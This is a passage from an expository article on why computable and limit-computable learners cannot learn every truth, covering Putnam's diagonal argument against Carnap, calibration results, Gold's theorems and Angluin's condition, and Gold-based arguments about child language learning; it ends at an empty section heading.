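# Truths that computable and computably approximable reasoners cannot learn

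## What it means for a machine to learn a truth

Computability theory began in the 1930s, when Alan Turing and others distinguished the questions that a program can answer from those that no program can. Formal learning theory studies whether a given method of forming beliefs from evidence will reach the truth if the evidence keeps coming. A family of theorems, the earliest from the 1960s, combines the two subjects by considering learners that are themselves programs. According to these theorems, every such learner misses some truth, however much data it receives. The proofs allow the learner unlimited memory and time, so faster hardware would not help. A learner that fails by one reasonable standard can succeed by another, so much depends on the definitions.

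### Data streams, predictors and priors

A data stream is an infinite sequence of bits revealed one at a time. The bits might record whether each raven in turn is black, or be the binary digits of π. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, calls the setting very general, since other learning problems can often be recoded as predicting the next bit. A stream is computable if some program, given any position n, prints the nth bit and stops. Roughly, a computable stream has a pattern that a finite description captures in full. There are uncountably many streams and only countably many programs, so most streams are not computable.

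A predictor is a rule that takes the bits seen so far and predicts the next bit or gives a probability for it. A total predictor answers on every input, while a partial one may run forever on some. For example, a predictor that reads the opening bits as the code number of a program, then runs that program to find the next bit, will hang if the program hangs.

A Bayesian reasoner is a predictor that starts from a prior, which assigns to every finite string x of bits a probability P(x) that the stream begins with x. The empty string gets probability 1, and P(x) equals P(x0) + P(x1), since one of the two bits must come next. After seeing x, the reasoner gives the next bit b the probability P(xb)/P(x). This is updating by conditionalization, in which the reasoner discards the possibilities that the data rule out and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. What a reasoner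 can learn depends heavily on its prior. The fair-coin prior gives every string of length n the probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a reasoner that starts from it still gives the next zero a probability of one half after a million zeros in a row. At the other extreme, a prior can put all its probability on one stream, and a reasoner with that prior expects every bit of the stream from the start.

### Three standards of success

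The most demanding standard is identification in the limit. The learner names a program after each bit of the stream, and it succeeds if it changes its answer only finitely many times and its final program produces the stream. Extrapolation requires only that, from some point on, the learner predict every next bit correctly, whether or not it can name the rule. Under the third standard, a learner that gives probabilities becomes confident of a stream if the probability it gives to the actual next bit tends to 1.

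A learner that identifies the right program can also extrapolate, since it can run that program to get the next bit. The reverse does not hold, as a small example shows. Consider the stream of all zeros, together with every stream that starts with k zeros and then switches to ones forever. Suppose a Bayesian gives the stream that switches after k zeros the weight 1/((k+1)(k+2)), so the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. These weights add up to 1, so the stream of all zeros gets weight 0.

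Now suppose the zeros never end. After k zeros, the surviving weights add up to 1/(k+1), and the learner gives the next zero a probability of (k+1)/(k+2). After 99 zeros that is 100/101, or about 99%, and it keeps climbing towards 1. The learner therefore does very well by the second and third standards. But if it must name the single most probable rule, it names "the ones start now" after every bit, because that stream always has the largest surviving weight, and it is wrong every time. It is also less confident about the pattern than about single bits. After 99 zeros, it gives only an even chance that the next hundred bits will all be zeros, and no chance that the zeros will go on forever.

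The example is a version of Nelson Goodman's riddle about emeralds that are green up to some date and blue afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes a "gruesome" rule that predicts, after each green emerald, that all later ones will be blue. If every emerald is green, every one of these predictions is false. The Bayesian above names the same false hypotheses as the gruesome rule, but its next-bit probabilities are very accurate because they combine all the surviving hypotheses, and most of the weight is on those that switch later.

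A predictor can extrapolate a stream correctly without becoming confident in its predictions. On a stream of all zeros, a predictor that always gives zero a probability of 0.51, whatever it has seen, favours the correct bit at every step but never becomes surer of it. In *Mechanical Turkeys*, Belot calls this diffident learning, in contrast to confident learning. The distinction matters because, for some classes of streams, there is a computable Bayesian that eventually always favours the correct bit on every stream in the class, but no computable Bayesian that learns them all confidently.

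### Why the problem looks easy

If we ignore computation and assume only that the true stream belongs to some countable collection, such as all computable streams, then two simple methods always work.

One strategy is to list the candidates in some order, perhaps from simple to complicated, and always predict with the first one that agrees with the data so far. If the true stream is jth in the list, at most j − 1 false candidates come before it. Each of these eventually disagrees with the data and is eliminated, and once they are all gone, the learner is always right. Every wrong prediction eliminates the candidate that made it, so the learner makes at most j − 1 wrong predictions.

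The other method starts with a prior that gives every candidate a positive weight. The true stream keeps its weight, w, while the data rule out false ones. For any ε > 0, all but finitely many of the false candidates together weigh less than ε. Once the data have ruled out the others, the true stream's share of the surviving weight is at least w/(w + ε). Its probability therefore tends to 1, and so does the probability the learner assigns to each correct next bit. The learner makes few mistakes with this method too. If it always bets on the bit it thinks more likely, every mistake eliminates at least half of the surviving weight, which can never fall below w. If w is one in a thousand, the learner makes at most nine mistakes.

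A single learner could learn every computable pattern, by all three standards at once, if it were given a list of programs that never hang and that together produce every computable stream. This list exists as a mathematical object, but no program can produce it, so a learner that had to compute it would fail. A program can easily list all programs, but many of these hang at some position and so produce no stream. No program can remove all the ones that hang and still keep at least one program for every computable stream. Similarly, the prior spread over all computable streams is a good prior, but no program computes it.

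### How close a program can come

No program can implement the ideal learner, so it matters how closely a program can approximate it. There are several degrees of approximation.

A real number is computable if a program, given any k, prints a fraction within 2⁻ᵏ of it and halts. A prior is computable if one program does this for the probability of every string.

Semicomputability is a weaker condition than computability. A program produces estimates that never fall and that approach the number from below, but it need not show how close they are. For example, suppose the programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and h is the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over every n whose program eventually stops. Running all the programs side by side, and adding 2⁻ⁿ whenever program n stops, gives a total that rises towards h. If h were also computable, one could wait until the total was less than 2⁻ⁿ short of h. A program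 n still running at that point could never stop, because its stopping would carry the total past h. This would solve the halting problem, which is to decide for any program whether it ever stops. Turing proved that no program can do this in all cases, so h is not computable.

The weakest grade is limit-computable, also called computably approximable. A program makes a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right value, but nothing indicates when it has settled. The standard example is whether a given program halts. The method starts with the guess 0, for "never halts", runs the program, and changes the guess to 1 if the program halts. The guess changes at most once, and the final guess is always right. Because the guesses can only rise, halting is also semicomputable. Whether exactly one of two programs halts is limit-computable but not semicomputable. The guess starts at 0, for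 "no", rises to 1 when one program halts, and returns to 0 if the other halts too. It changes at most twice, but it can fall as well as rise.

In *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, Hilary Putnam (1965) studied procedures that may change their answer finitely often and need not announce when they are done. He remarked that even after such a procedure has reached the correct answer, "we are never sure that we have the correct answer". For halting, no program can always detect when the procedure's guess is final. If one could, we could wait for its signal and read off the answer, which would solve the halting problem. An ornithologist who conjectures that all ravens are black until she sees a white one is in much the same position. She too changes her mind at most once, and if every raven is black, she can never tell from her observations that she can stop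 looking.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, compare a limit-computable function to an anytime algorithm, which can be interrupted at any point for a provisional answer. The answer will be close to correct if the program has run long enough, but how long that takes is unknown. They hold that any ideal model of learning must be at least limit-computable, since otherwise no ordinary machine could even approximate it. Sterkenburg gives approximability less weight, because a predictor has to issue a prediction in each round, so someone has to decide when to stop refining the estimate. If a program makes that decision, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, with the usual limits. If no program can make it, then being able to approximate the ideal does not make it usable. This seems right about practical use, but approximable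 learners are still worth studying, because a theorem that covers them as well as the computable ones rules out much more.

### Sentences sorted by their quantifiers

Some of the truths at issue are sentences of arithmetic, which logicians sort by the quantifiers at the front, "for all" and "there is". In the table, F stands for a property that a program can check in finite time for any given numbers. The examples follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions*, and each concerns a fixed program p.

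| Type | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | There is an n such that F(n) | p stops when started on input 0 |
| Π1 | For all n, F(n) | p never stops when started on input 0 |
| Π2 | For all m there is an n such that F(m, n) | p stops on every input |
| Σ2 | There is an m such that for all n, F(m, n) | p stops on only finitely many inputs |

A search will eventually find a witness for any true Σ1 sentence and a counterexample to any false Π1 sentence, so guessing and revising at most once gives the right answer in the end for both types. No such search is enough for Π2 and Σ2 sentences. Even if p has stopped on the first thousand inputs, it may run forever on the next, and if it has been running on one input for a year, it may still stop tomorrow.

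Putnam proved that limit-computable yes-or-no questions are exactly those whose "yes" can be put in both the Σ2 form and the Π2 form. If the guesses settle on the truth, "yes" is correct exactly when there is a stage after which every guess is "yes", which has the Σ2 form. It is also correct exactly when every stage is followed by a later one at which the guess is "yes", which has the Π2 form. For the other direction, suppose that both "yes" and "no" have descriptions of the Σ2 form. Then the correct answer has a witness m that no n ever refutes, and the incorrect answer has none. A program can list the possible witnesses for both answers together and always give the answer that goes with the earliest one not yet refuted. Its guesses settle on the truth for the same reason that working down a list of candidate streams does.

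The statement "program p stops on every input" has no Σ2 form, so no program can make guesses that settle on the right answer for every p, even with unlimited time. The difficulty arises only when one program must answer for every p, because for any single p, either a program that prints "true" or one that prints "false" is right.

### Two claims that sound alike

That last point applies to streams as well, and overlooking it leads to most misreadings of the theorems. Two claims need to be kept apart:

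- For every learner there is a truth it misses.
- There is a truth that every learner misses.

If there is a truth that no learner can learn, then every learner has some truth it cannot learn. The converse does not hold, just as every whole number has a larger one but no whole number is larger than all the others. The word "unlearnable" does not distinguish these two claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Formal Learning Theory* uses separate terms for succeeding on a stream and solving a problem. A method succeeds on a stream if it converges to the hypothesis that is correct for that stream, and it solves a problem only if it succeeds on every stream that the background knowledge allows. A problem can therefore be unsolvable even if, for each of its streams, some method succeeds.

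The second claim is false for computable streams. A predictor with the program for a computable stream S built in always predicts the next bit of S, whatever data it has seen, so it never makes a mistake on S. The Bayesian counterpart is a prior concentrated on S. Belot notes that such a prior is computable exactly when the stream is. A learner need not be this dogmatic to learn S. Suppose a prior puts half its weight on S and spreads the other half as a fair coin would. This prior is still computable, and it gives every finite string a positive probability. After n bits of S, the probability of S is 1/(1 + 2⁻ⁿ), which exceeds 99.9% by the tenth bit.

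Most of the theorems are therefore of the first kind. Their model is Putnam's diagonal argument, which uses a learner's own predictions to build a stream that defeats it. In Sterkenburg's version, the defeating stream is computable, so some other computable predictor gets every bit right. Results of the second kind must use uncomputable streams, which no program can have built in. The first claim still matters even though any missed stream can be added to the learner's prior. The improved learner will succeed on that stream, but it is also a program, so it misses another computable stream.

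## Putnam's diagonal argument against a universal learning machine

Putnam aimed his diagonal argument at the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who worked mainly on inductive logic from 1942 until his death in 1970. Deductive logic determines whether one statement follows from others. Carnap wanted an inductive logic that would measure how strongly evidence supports a statement that does not follow from it, such as "the next raven will be black." He called this quantity the degree of confirmation and thought of it as partial entailment. It was to depend only on the logical relation between hypothesis and evidence, not on anyone's opinion.

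### Carnap's degree of confirmation

In *On Inductive Logic* (1945), Carnap started from complete descriptions of a small world. With four objects and one property, there are 16 descriptions, each written as a string of four bits. Each string gets a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1. They serve as a prior, and conditionalizing on the evidence gives the degree of confirmation.

Equal weights would give the fair-coin prior. Carnap rejected it because using it would mean "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations". He instead divided the weight equally among the possible numbers of ones, and then equally among the strings with each number. Four objects can include zero, one, two, three or four ones, so each number gets 1/5. Only one string has four ones, and it gets the whole 1/5, while the four strings with three ones get 1/20 each. After 111, the probability of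 another 1 is therefore 1/5 divided by (1/5 + 1/20), which is 4/5. For a single property and any number of observations, the same weights give the next bit a probability of

(ones + 1)/(bits + 2)

of being 1. This formula is Laplace's rule of succession.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, Carnap later studied a continuum of rules rather than committing to this one. The rules differ in how fast their probabilities approach the observed frequency. He still required symmetry, which gives two strings with the same number of ones the same weight, because he thought logic should not discriminate between individuals.

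### Putnam's two conditions

Putnam wrote his criticism in the mid-1950s and published it in 1963, in a volume on Carnap's philosophy. In a radio talk from the same period, he described a system of inductive logic as a design for a learning machine. He argued that if there were one correct degree of confirmation, a machine that based its predictions on it would be the "cleverest possible" learning machine.

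Carnap had not claimed as much. As Sterkenburg points out, Carnap agreed that no machine could invent scientific hypotheses from observations. He also held that degrees of confirmation are not computable in general, because inductive logic contains deductive logic, which is undecidable for rich languages. But he expected them to be computable in restricted cases, and they are in the simple languages he had worked out. Putnam's argument concerns cases like these, except that the objects also come in a fixed order, so that a description of them becomes a data stream.

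Putnam set two conditions on an adequate method:

1. On every computable stream, the probability that the method gives to the actual next bit eventually rises above 1/2 and stays there.
2. The method is computable.

He justified the first condition by arguing that scientists would eventually detect any computable pattern, so a faithful reconstruction of their reasoning should detect it too. He said a method that violated the second would be "of no use to anybody". Some later versions of the first condition require the probability to tend to 1, which is the confident learning described above. No method meets both conditions, whichever version of the first we use.

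### The proof

Given any computable predictor, we can build a stream against it one bit at a time. We assume for now that the predictor's probabilities are exact fractions. At each step, we run the predictor on the bits chosen so far and choose the next bit to be the one it considers less probable, or 1 if there is a tie. The probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to 1, so the chosen bit's probability is never greater than 1/2.

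The stream is computable, because a program can find the nth bit by carrying out the first n steps, each of which finishes. The predictor gives every bit a probability of at most 1/2, so it fails the first condition on this stream, although it has met the second. Since the predictor was arbitrary, no computable predictor meets both conditions.

The argument does not use Bayes's theorem, so it applies to any mechanical method that predicts from the data alone. If the method outputs a bit instead of probabilities, we make the next bit of the sequence the opposite of each prediction, so the method is wrong at every step.

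If the probabilities are computable real numbers, no program can always decide whether one is at most 1/2. At step n, the program can instead use a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of the predictor's probability. The predictor then gives the chosen bit a probability of at most 1/2 + 2⁻ⁿ, so it still never becomes confident in the correct bit.

Avoiding the proof's conclusion requires weakening one of its conditions. Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, proposed in 1964, satisfies the first condition by relaxing the requirement of full computability.

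### Laplace's rule on its own diagonal stream

The construction is easy to carry out by hand against Laplace's rule.

| Bits so far | Probability of 1 | Bit chosen | Probability given to that bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10101 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 |

Whenever there are equally many ones and zeros, the rule gives each bit probability 1/2, and the tie-break makes the next bit 1. The ones are then one ahead, so the rule gives 1 the higher probability, and the next bit is 0. The stream is therefore 101010... forever. The probabilities given to the zeros are 1/3, 2/5, 3/7 and so on, rising towards 1/2 but never reaching it.

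Logarithmic loss is a standard way to score such predictions. If the predictor gave the actual bit probability p, its loss is −log₂ p, which is 0 for p = 1, 1 for p = 1/2 and 2 for p = 1/4. This is roughly the number of binary digits needed to record the bit in a code based on the predictor's probabilities. On a diagonal stream p is never more than 1/2, so the total loss after n steps is at least n, or at least n − 3 with the rounding described above. Copying out the raw data also takes one digit per bit, so the predictor does not compress the stream, even though a short program generates all of it.

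The six probabilities in the last column multiply to 1/140, so Laplace's rule loses about 7.1 digits, slightly more than the 6 that a fair-coin predictor would lose. After 100 bits, Laplace's rule has lost about 103 digits and the fair-coin predictor 100. A predictor with the alternating stream built in loses nothing, so its lead over Laplace's rule grows without limit.

### Putnam's original proof

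Putnam's own proof was more involved. Sterkenburg notes that Putnam based it on Gödel's. It rests on a weaker form of the second condition, which requires only that, at any point in the stream, one can compute how many ones in a row would raise the probability of another 1 above 1/2. The probabilities themselves need not be computable.

That is enough to build a stream that defeats the method. The stream has ones for the computed length, then a zero, then ones for a newly computed length, and so on. The method gives each of these zeros a probability below 1/2, and there are infinitely many of them, so it never reaches a point after which it always favours the correct bit. Against Laplace's rule, a run of a single 1 is always long enough, and the result is again 1010....

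Any computable method that meets the first condition also meets Putnam's weaker second one. An endless run of ones is a computable pattern, so the probability of another 1 must eventually exceed 1/2, and a program can keep checking until it does. This argument also covers a case that the rounding above left open, in which the probability of the actual bit stays slightly above 1/2 forever. But Putnam's stream guarantees a bad prediction only at the zeros, while the short proof produces one at every step.

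### What Putnam proposed instead

Putnam took the result to show a defect in Carnap's approach in particular. He thought prediction needs theories, and he found it incredible that a machine could predict as well as the best scientist with the best theories just by applying a formula to the observations. His alternative, a version of the hypothetico-deductive method, works like the earlier strategy of going down a list of candidates, except that scientists supply the list by proposing hypotheses over time. The method will settle on the true hypothesis if that hypothesis is computable and someone eventually proposes it.

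As Sterkenburg recounts in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, the philosophers Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour argued in 1994 that the method's success depends on how its hypotheses are proposed. If a program generates the proposals, the whole method is a program, so it has a diagonal stream whose rule it never proposes. If the proposals include every computable hypothesis, the method depends on outside help, since no program can generate that list. A Bayesian with the same help would also succeed.

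Putnam saw part of this himself. He wrote that if a method's predictions depend only on the observations, then either they are not computable in practice or "some law will elude the method altogether". He left the invention of hypotheses to something outside the method, presumably human creativity, but gave no reason to think that creativity can do what no program can. His theorem therefore counts equally against every mechanical method and is no reason to prefer his own method to Carnap's. Carnap agreed that theories are indispensable and concluded that inductive logic should be extended to the language of theories, which he had not yet attempted.

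### Is the diagonal stream contrived?

Carnap also objected that the first condition is too strong. One of Putnam's examples was a row of objects in which those at the prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap replied that "no physicist would seriously consider a law like Putnam's prime number law". He was willing to consider only laws of finite span, in which each bit depends on a fixed number of bits immediately before it. A diagonal stream might seem even more artificial than the primes, since it is constructed only to defeat one particular method.

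The alternating stream is a good test of this objection because it follows a simple law of very short span, in which each bit is the opposite of the one before. Laplace's rule misses this pattern because it counts ones without tracking their order.

No symmetric prior can become confident of the alternating stream. Suppose the data so far are x. The strings x10 and x01 contain the same number of ones, so a symmetric prior gives them the same probability. They cannot both occur, so given x, neither can have a probability above 1/2. The reasoner therefore never gives the next two bits being 10 a probability above 1/2, however long the alternation has lasted. This is true even of symmetric priors that no program can compute, so symmetry causes the failure here, not computability. Carnap could fairly answer that his published systems were not meant for ordered data, and he planned different ones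 for that purpose.

The obvious remedy is a method that takes order into account. One such method keeps separate tallies of the bits that follow a 1 and the bits that follow a 0, and applies Laplace's rule to each. It learns the alternating stream easily. After ten 1s, each followed by a 0, it gives a probability of 11/12 that a 0 will follow the next 1. But this method is computable too, so it fails on its own diagonal stream, which is 110 followed by 1100 repeated forever. A method with a separate tally for each possible pair of preceding bits learns that stream but fails on its own diagonal stream, which eventually repeats 11100010 forever. All of these streams eventually follow laws of finite span, the kind that Carnap was willing to consider.

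A cleverer method can learn every stream that follows a deterministic law of finite span. A program can list these streams, so a computable prior can give each of them a positive weight. The diagonal stream for that prior follows no law of finite span, and someone who shares Carnap's view of what physicists take seriously might not mind missing it. This is a reasonable defence of a method with limited aims, but it gives up on a universal method. The missed pattern also does not have to be much more complicated than the method, since the program for the diagonal stream is the method's own program with a few extra lines.

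### The calibration debate

In the 1980s statisticians used much the same construction to answer a question about weather forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days to which she gives a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian assigns probability 1 to being well calibrated. He doubted, but did not rule out, that some prior could guarantee calibration whatever the weather.

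Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that none can. He imagined weather whose true chance of rain depends on the forecast and always differs from it. For example, if the forecast is 30%, the chance of rain is 80%. A forecaster who says 30% on infinitely many days will see rain on about 80% of them.

A simpler version does not involve chance. Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, credits it to Oakes and to Dawid's published comment on Oakes. In this version, it snows exactly when the forecast probability of snow is below 1/2, so every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points. This is the same diagonal stream, except that a forecast of exactly 1/2 is followed by 0 instead of 1. Choosing the forecast at random does not help if the weather can depend on the probability announced, although Belot mentions variants of the game that a randomizing forecaster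 can win.

A forecaster can be calibrated on average and still fail in this way. On the stream 1010..., the forecasts of Laplace's rule approach 1/2, and half the bits are ones, so the averages match. But on the odd-numbered bits, the forecast is always 1/2 and the bit is always 1. Dawid therefore considered a stricter standard, calibration on every selection of days that a computable rule can make before the outcomes are known. In *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, Dawid (1985) proved that any two sequences of forecasts that meet this standard must agree in the long run, and he proposed treating the agreed values as objective probabilities.

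The statistician Mark Schervish, commenting on that paper, remarked that as far as he knew nature was not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians". He had also proved a result of the second kind distinguished earlier, that there are streams, necessarily uncomputable, on which no computable forecaster meets Dawid's standard. On these streams, computable forecasts therefore supply no agreed values to serve as objective probabilities.

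Dawid replied that every computable Bayesian assigns probability zero to the set of these streams, so in that sense they must be rare. But that probability comes from the Bayesian's own prior. Every Bayesian is just as certain of being well calibrated, even one facing the weather Oakes described.

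## Gold's theorems on identifying a rule from examples

Putnam's learning machines and Dawid's forecasters had to predict what comes next. E. Mark Gold's 1967 paper *Language Identification in the Limit* studied the harder task of naming the rule behind the data. Its model was a child who hears sentences and works out the grammar of the language. The result usually called Gold's theorem concerns learners that see only correct examples, and it holds whether or not the learner is computable. Another result in the paper concerns learners with complete information, and it holds only because the learner is a program.

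### The game

Gold treated a language as a set of strings, its grammatical sentences. The theorems are the same for sets of whole numbers, which are easier to work with. The learner knows a class of languages that includes the true one. It receives data about the true language one item at a time and names a language after each item, usually by giving a grammar or a program. The learner identifies the language in the limit if it eventually settles on one correct answer. To identify a class, a single learner must identify every language in it, in whatever order the data arrive.

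Gold considered two kinds of data. With positive examples alone, the learner sees a sequence, called a text, that contains only members of the language. They may come in any order and with repeats, but every member must appear at least once. With complete information, the learner eventually sees every string, labeled as belonging to the language or not. For a set of whole numbers, complete information amounts to a data stream whose nth bit is 1 if n is in the set and 0 otherwise. A text gives less information, because if the number 7 has not appeared after a million examples, it may be outside the set or it may still appear later.

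### Why positive examples are not enough

Gold proved that no learner can identify, from positive examples, a class that contains every finite set and at least one infinite set. Suppose the class includes {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, together with the set of all positive whole numbers, and an adversary chooses the examples. She repeats 1 until the learner names {1}, then repeats 2 until the learner names {1, 2}, then moves on to 3, and so on.

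Suppose she gets stuck because the learner never names {1, 2, 3}, however often she repeats the 3. Her examples are then a complete text for {1, 2, 3}, which the learner has failed to identify. If she never gets stuck, every whole number eventually appears, so the true language is the infinite set. But the learner has named {1}, then {1, 2}, then {1, 2, 3}, and so on, changing its guess infinitely often.

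A learner might always name the set of numbers it has seen so far. It identifies every finite set, since all the members eventually appear, but on the text 1, 2, 3, ... it changes its answer after every example. Another learner might do the same until it has seen 1,000 different numbers and then switch permanently to the set of all whole numbers. It identifies that infinite set, but it is wrong forever about {1, 2, ..., 1000}, and no example can correct it because every member of {1, 2, ..., 1000} is also a whole number.

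The proof does not require the learner to be computable, because the adversary only reacts to the learner's answers, however they are produced. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) gives the proof for learners that are arbitrary functions from data to guesses. Even a learner that could solve the halting problem would fail in the same way. It would lack the information it needs, since any finite sample from the infinite set is also a sample from some finite one.

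Working down a list of candidates succeeds on data streams but fails here, because the examples never contradict a false candidate that contains the true language. If the infinite set comes before {1, 2} in the list, the learner will never reach {1, 2}. Putting all the smaller sets first doesn't help, because there are infinitely many of them, which leaves no place in the list for the infinite set.

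Gold's theorem is of the first kind distinguished earlier, since every learner fails to identify some language in the class, though each language can be identified by some learner. Johnson found that several writers on cognition had overlooked this. Jeffrey Elman and colleagues suggested in 1996 that relative clauses might make a language unlearnable in Gold's sense, and Terrence Deacon attributed unlearnability to the layered structure of sentences. But the sets in Gold's proof are very simple. The difficulty comes from how they are nested, and an infinite class in which no two languages share a sentence is trivial to identify, however complicated each language is.

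### Angluin's condition

In 1980 Dana Angluin showed that a learner can identify a countable class of languages from positive examples exactly when every language in the class has a tell-tale. A tell-tale of a language L is a finite subset T of L such that no language in the class both contains T and is a proper subset of L. Once all of T has appeared, the learner can name L without the risk that the true language is a proper subset of L.

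The condition is sufficient because the learner can again work down a list, naming the first language that contains every example so far, if it now also checks that the language's whole tell-tale has appeared among the examples. A false language earlier in the list cannot pass both tests forever. It would have to contain the whole true language, and the true language would have to contain the false one's tell-tale, which the condition rules out.

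This condition is also necessary. Suppose a learner identifies L. Then some finite list of examples from L locks the learner, meaning that it names L after seeing the list and no further examples from L change its answer. Otherwise an adversary could always find examples from L that change the answer, and by also including the members of L one at a time, she could build a complete text on which the learner never settles. The examples in the locking list form a tell-tale. If a smaller language in the class contained them all, the adversary could show the locking list and continue with examples from that language, and the learner would wrongly keep naming L.

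The cautious learner can identify every finite set because each one is its own tell-tale. If we add the set of all whole numbers to this class, that set has no tell-tale, because any finite part of it is itself a smaller set in the class. In the class of sets that each leave out exactly one whole number, no set contains another, so even the empty set serves as a tell-tale for each. A learner can identify these sets by always naming the one that lacks the smallest number not yet seen.

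These arguments again allow uncomputable learners. A computable learner also needs a program that lists a tell-tale for each language. Similar conditions are still needed when approximate answers are accepted. *Language learnability in the limit for general metrics* (Alves, 2021) uses locking lists to prove a necessary condition that applies under any measure of distance between languages, with Gold's theorem as a special case.

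### Where computability is the obstacle

With complete information, working down a list of candidate rules succeeds again, so an unrestricted learner can identify the class of all computable streams, but no computable learner can.

The proof is another diagonal argument. Suppose a computable learner identifies every computable stream, and let p be the program it names after the bits x. The streams x000... and x111... are both computable, and p cannot produce both, so on at least one of them the learner must eventually name a different program. We can find such a change by running the learner on x0, x1, x00, x11 and so on until its answer differs from p. We then add the bits that changed the answer to x and repeat the search. Every search finishes, so the resulting stream is computable, but the learner changes its answer infinitely often on it, which contradicts the assumption.

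The search needs a learner that always answers, but a learner that sometimes hangs can't learn any more than one that always answers. Fortnow, Gasarch and colleagues point out in *Extremes in the Degrees of Inferability* that a learner that always answers can imitate one that sometimes hangs. It repeats the latest answer the other learner produces within a time limit that grows with the data. There is also a stream that the unrestricted learner fails to learn, but no program computes that stream, so it lies outside the class.

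Gold proved that computable learners with complete information can still identify large classes, including the class of all primitive recursive sets. A program can decide membership in such a set using only loops whose length it fixes before starting them, so it always halts. Another program can list all programs of this type, and the learner can try them in order.

Larger classes are difficult because programs can hang, as an example from Fortnow and colleagues illustrates. Their example uses sequences of numbers instead of bits. One class contains every computable sequence in which the entry at position 17 is the code number of a program for that very sequence. A learner identifies it by waiting for that entry and naming the program. Another class contains every sequence that is zero from some point on, and a learner identifies it by assuming that the zeros have already begun. No single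 computable learner identifies both classes. It could trust the entry at position 17 until the program there outputs a wrong number, but a program that hangs never does, and the learner cannot tell that it has hung.

Extra information about running times can remove this obstacle. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) describes work by Papazov and Flammarion in which learners of computable functions also observe facts such as time bounds. A learner that knows how long the right program may take at each position can discard any program that takes longer.

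A program can also learn every computable sequence if the standard for learning is weak enough. Fortnow and colleagues give a short proof of a theorem by the logician Leo Harrington that a single computable learner, given any computable sequence, eventually names only programs that are correct at all but finitely many positions. But the learner may change its answer forever, and the errors may always include the next position, so it need not be able to predict anything.

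### Which oracles restore success

An oracle is an imaginary device that answers yes-or-no questions about some fixed set. A program with an oracle for the halting problem can identify every computable stream using Gold's method. It names the first program that gives the right bit at every position seen so far. Before running a program at any position, it uses the oracle to check whether that run will stop.

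Adleman and Blum (1991), in *Inductive inference and unsolvability*, proved that identifying all computable functions is exactly as hard as deciding in the limit whether a given program stops on every input, and that both are strictly easier than the halting problem. An oracle is therefore sufficient if and only if a program that consults it can guess whether any given program stops on every input, with guesses that eventually settle on the right answer. Logicians call such an oracle high. The usual definition requires the halting problem for programs that consult the oracle to be at least as hard as the halting problem for programs that consult an oracle for the ordinary halting problem.

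A high oracle is easily shown to be enough. The learner names the first program in a list that it currently believes stops on every input and in which it has not yet found an error. Suppose a program comes before the first correct one. If it fails to stop on some input, the learner rules it out once its guesses about that program settle. If it always stops but is wrong, the learner rules it out on finding an error. The converse, that only a high oracle is enough, is much harder to prove.

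Fortnow and colleagues showed that some uncomputable oracles do not help a learner at all. Even the halting oracle adds nothing if the learner can consult it only finitely often on each stream. An ordinary program can replace the oracle's answers with its own guesses about which programs halt. Only finitely many of those guesses matter, and they are all correct from some point on, so the program ends up naming the same rule as the learner with the oracle.

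### How children learn a language

Gold's theorem became famous through an argument about innate knowledge. Adults seldom tell children which sentences are ungrammatical, so children apparently learn from positive examples. If a child could consider any language, the possibilities would include a nested sequence like the one in the proof, and no learner could identify them all. Since children do learn their languages, something must limit the grammars they consider, and because these limits operate so early in life, they must be innate.

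Critics of this argument often say that Gold's learner is unrealistically neutral. Fiona Cowie objected that children do not test every possible grammar, and suggested that a general preference for certain hypotheses might be enough. Johnson answers that the theorem covers every learner, including those with biases, strategies and poor memories. A bias can help a learner identify some languages in the class, but the learner will then miss others.

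Jesse Prinz proposed instead that children predict what they will hear and treat a failed prediction as evidence that their rule is wrong. Johnson gives the same answer, because such a learner is still a function from data to guesses. That is correct for texts in an arbitrary order, but it does not refute Prinz's proposal, which is more plausible as a claim about the speech that children hear. Suppose that parents use every grammatical sentence of up to five words before a child turns three, every sentence of six words before she turns four, and so on. A sentence that is missing by its date must then be ungrammatical, so the child eventually has complete information about which sentences are grammatical.

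Gold found an extreme case of this. If a primitive recursive program generates the order of the examples, a computable learner can identify every language whose sentences a program can list. The learner can then find the program that generates the text, and that program lists the language. Parents don't order their sentences this way, and Johnson sees no psychological interest in the result. But it shows how much Gold's theorem depends on the adversary's freedom to choose the order.

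Johnson's own objection is that the argument uses "learnable" in two senses. Children acquire a language in normal surroundings within a few years, after perhaps 4.3 million sentences by one estimate, and they only need to come close to the language around them. Identification in the limit allows unlimited time but requires exact success on every possible text, however strange. Neither kind of success implies the other. If identification had a deadline of n sentences, no learner could identify both of two languages that share even one sentence, because an adversary could repeat that sentence n times. So the fact that children acquire languages does not show that human languages form an identifiable class, as the argument requires.

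This objection seems decisive. The theorem also doesn't cover innateness, so even a sound argument that children's hypotheses are limited would not show where the limits come from. The premise that infants learn from positive examples alone is also in dispute; *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) calls it "now-contentious". Gold ruled out a learner that succeeds on every possible grammar with the examples in every possible order, but no theory of how children learn language needs such a learner. According to Shafer's lecture notes, *Language Identification in the Limit* (2021), Gold's model was popular until the 1980s, when Leslie Valiant introduced the PAC model. In that model, the examples come at random from a fixed distribution, and the learner only has to be approximately right, with high probability, after a limited number of them.

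### Generating without identifying

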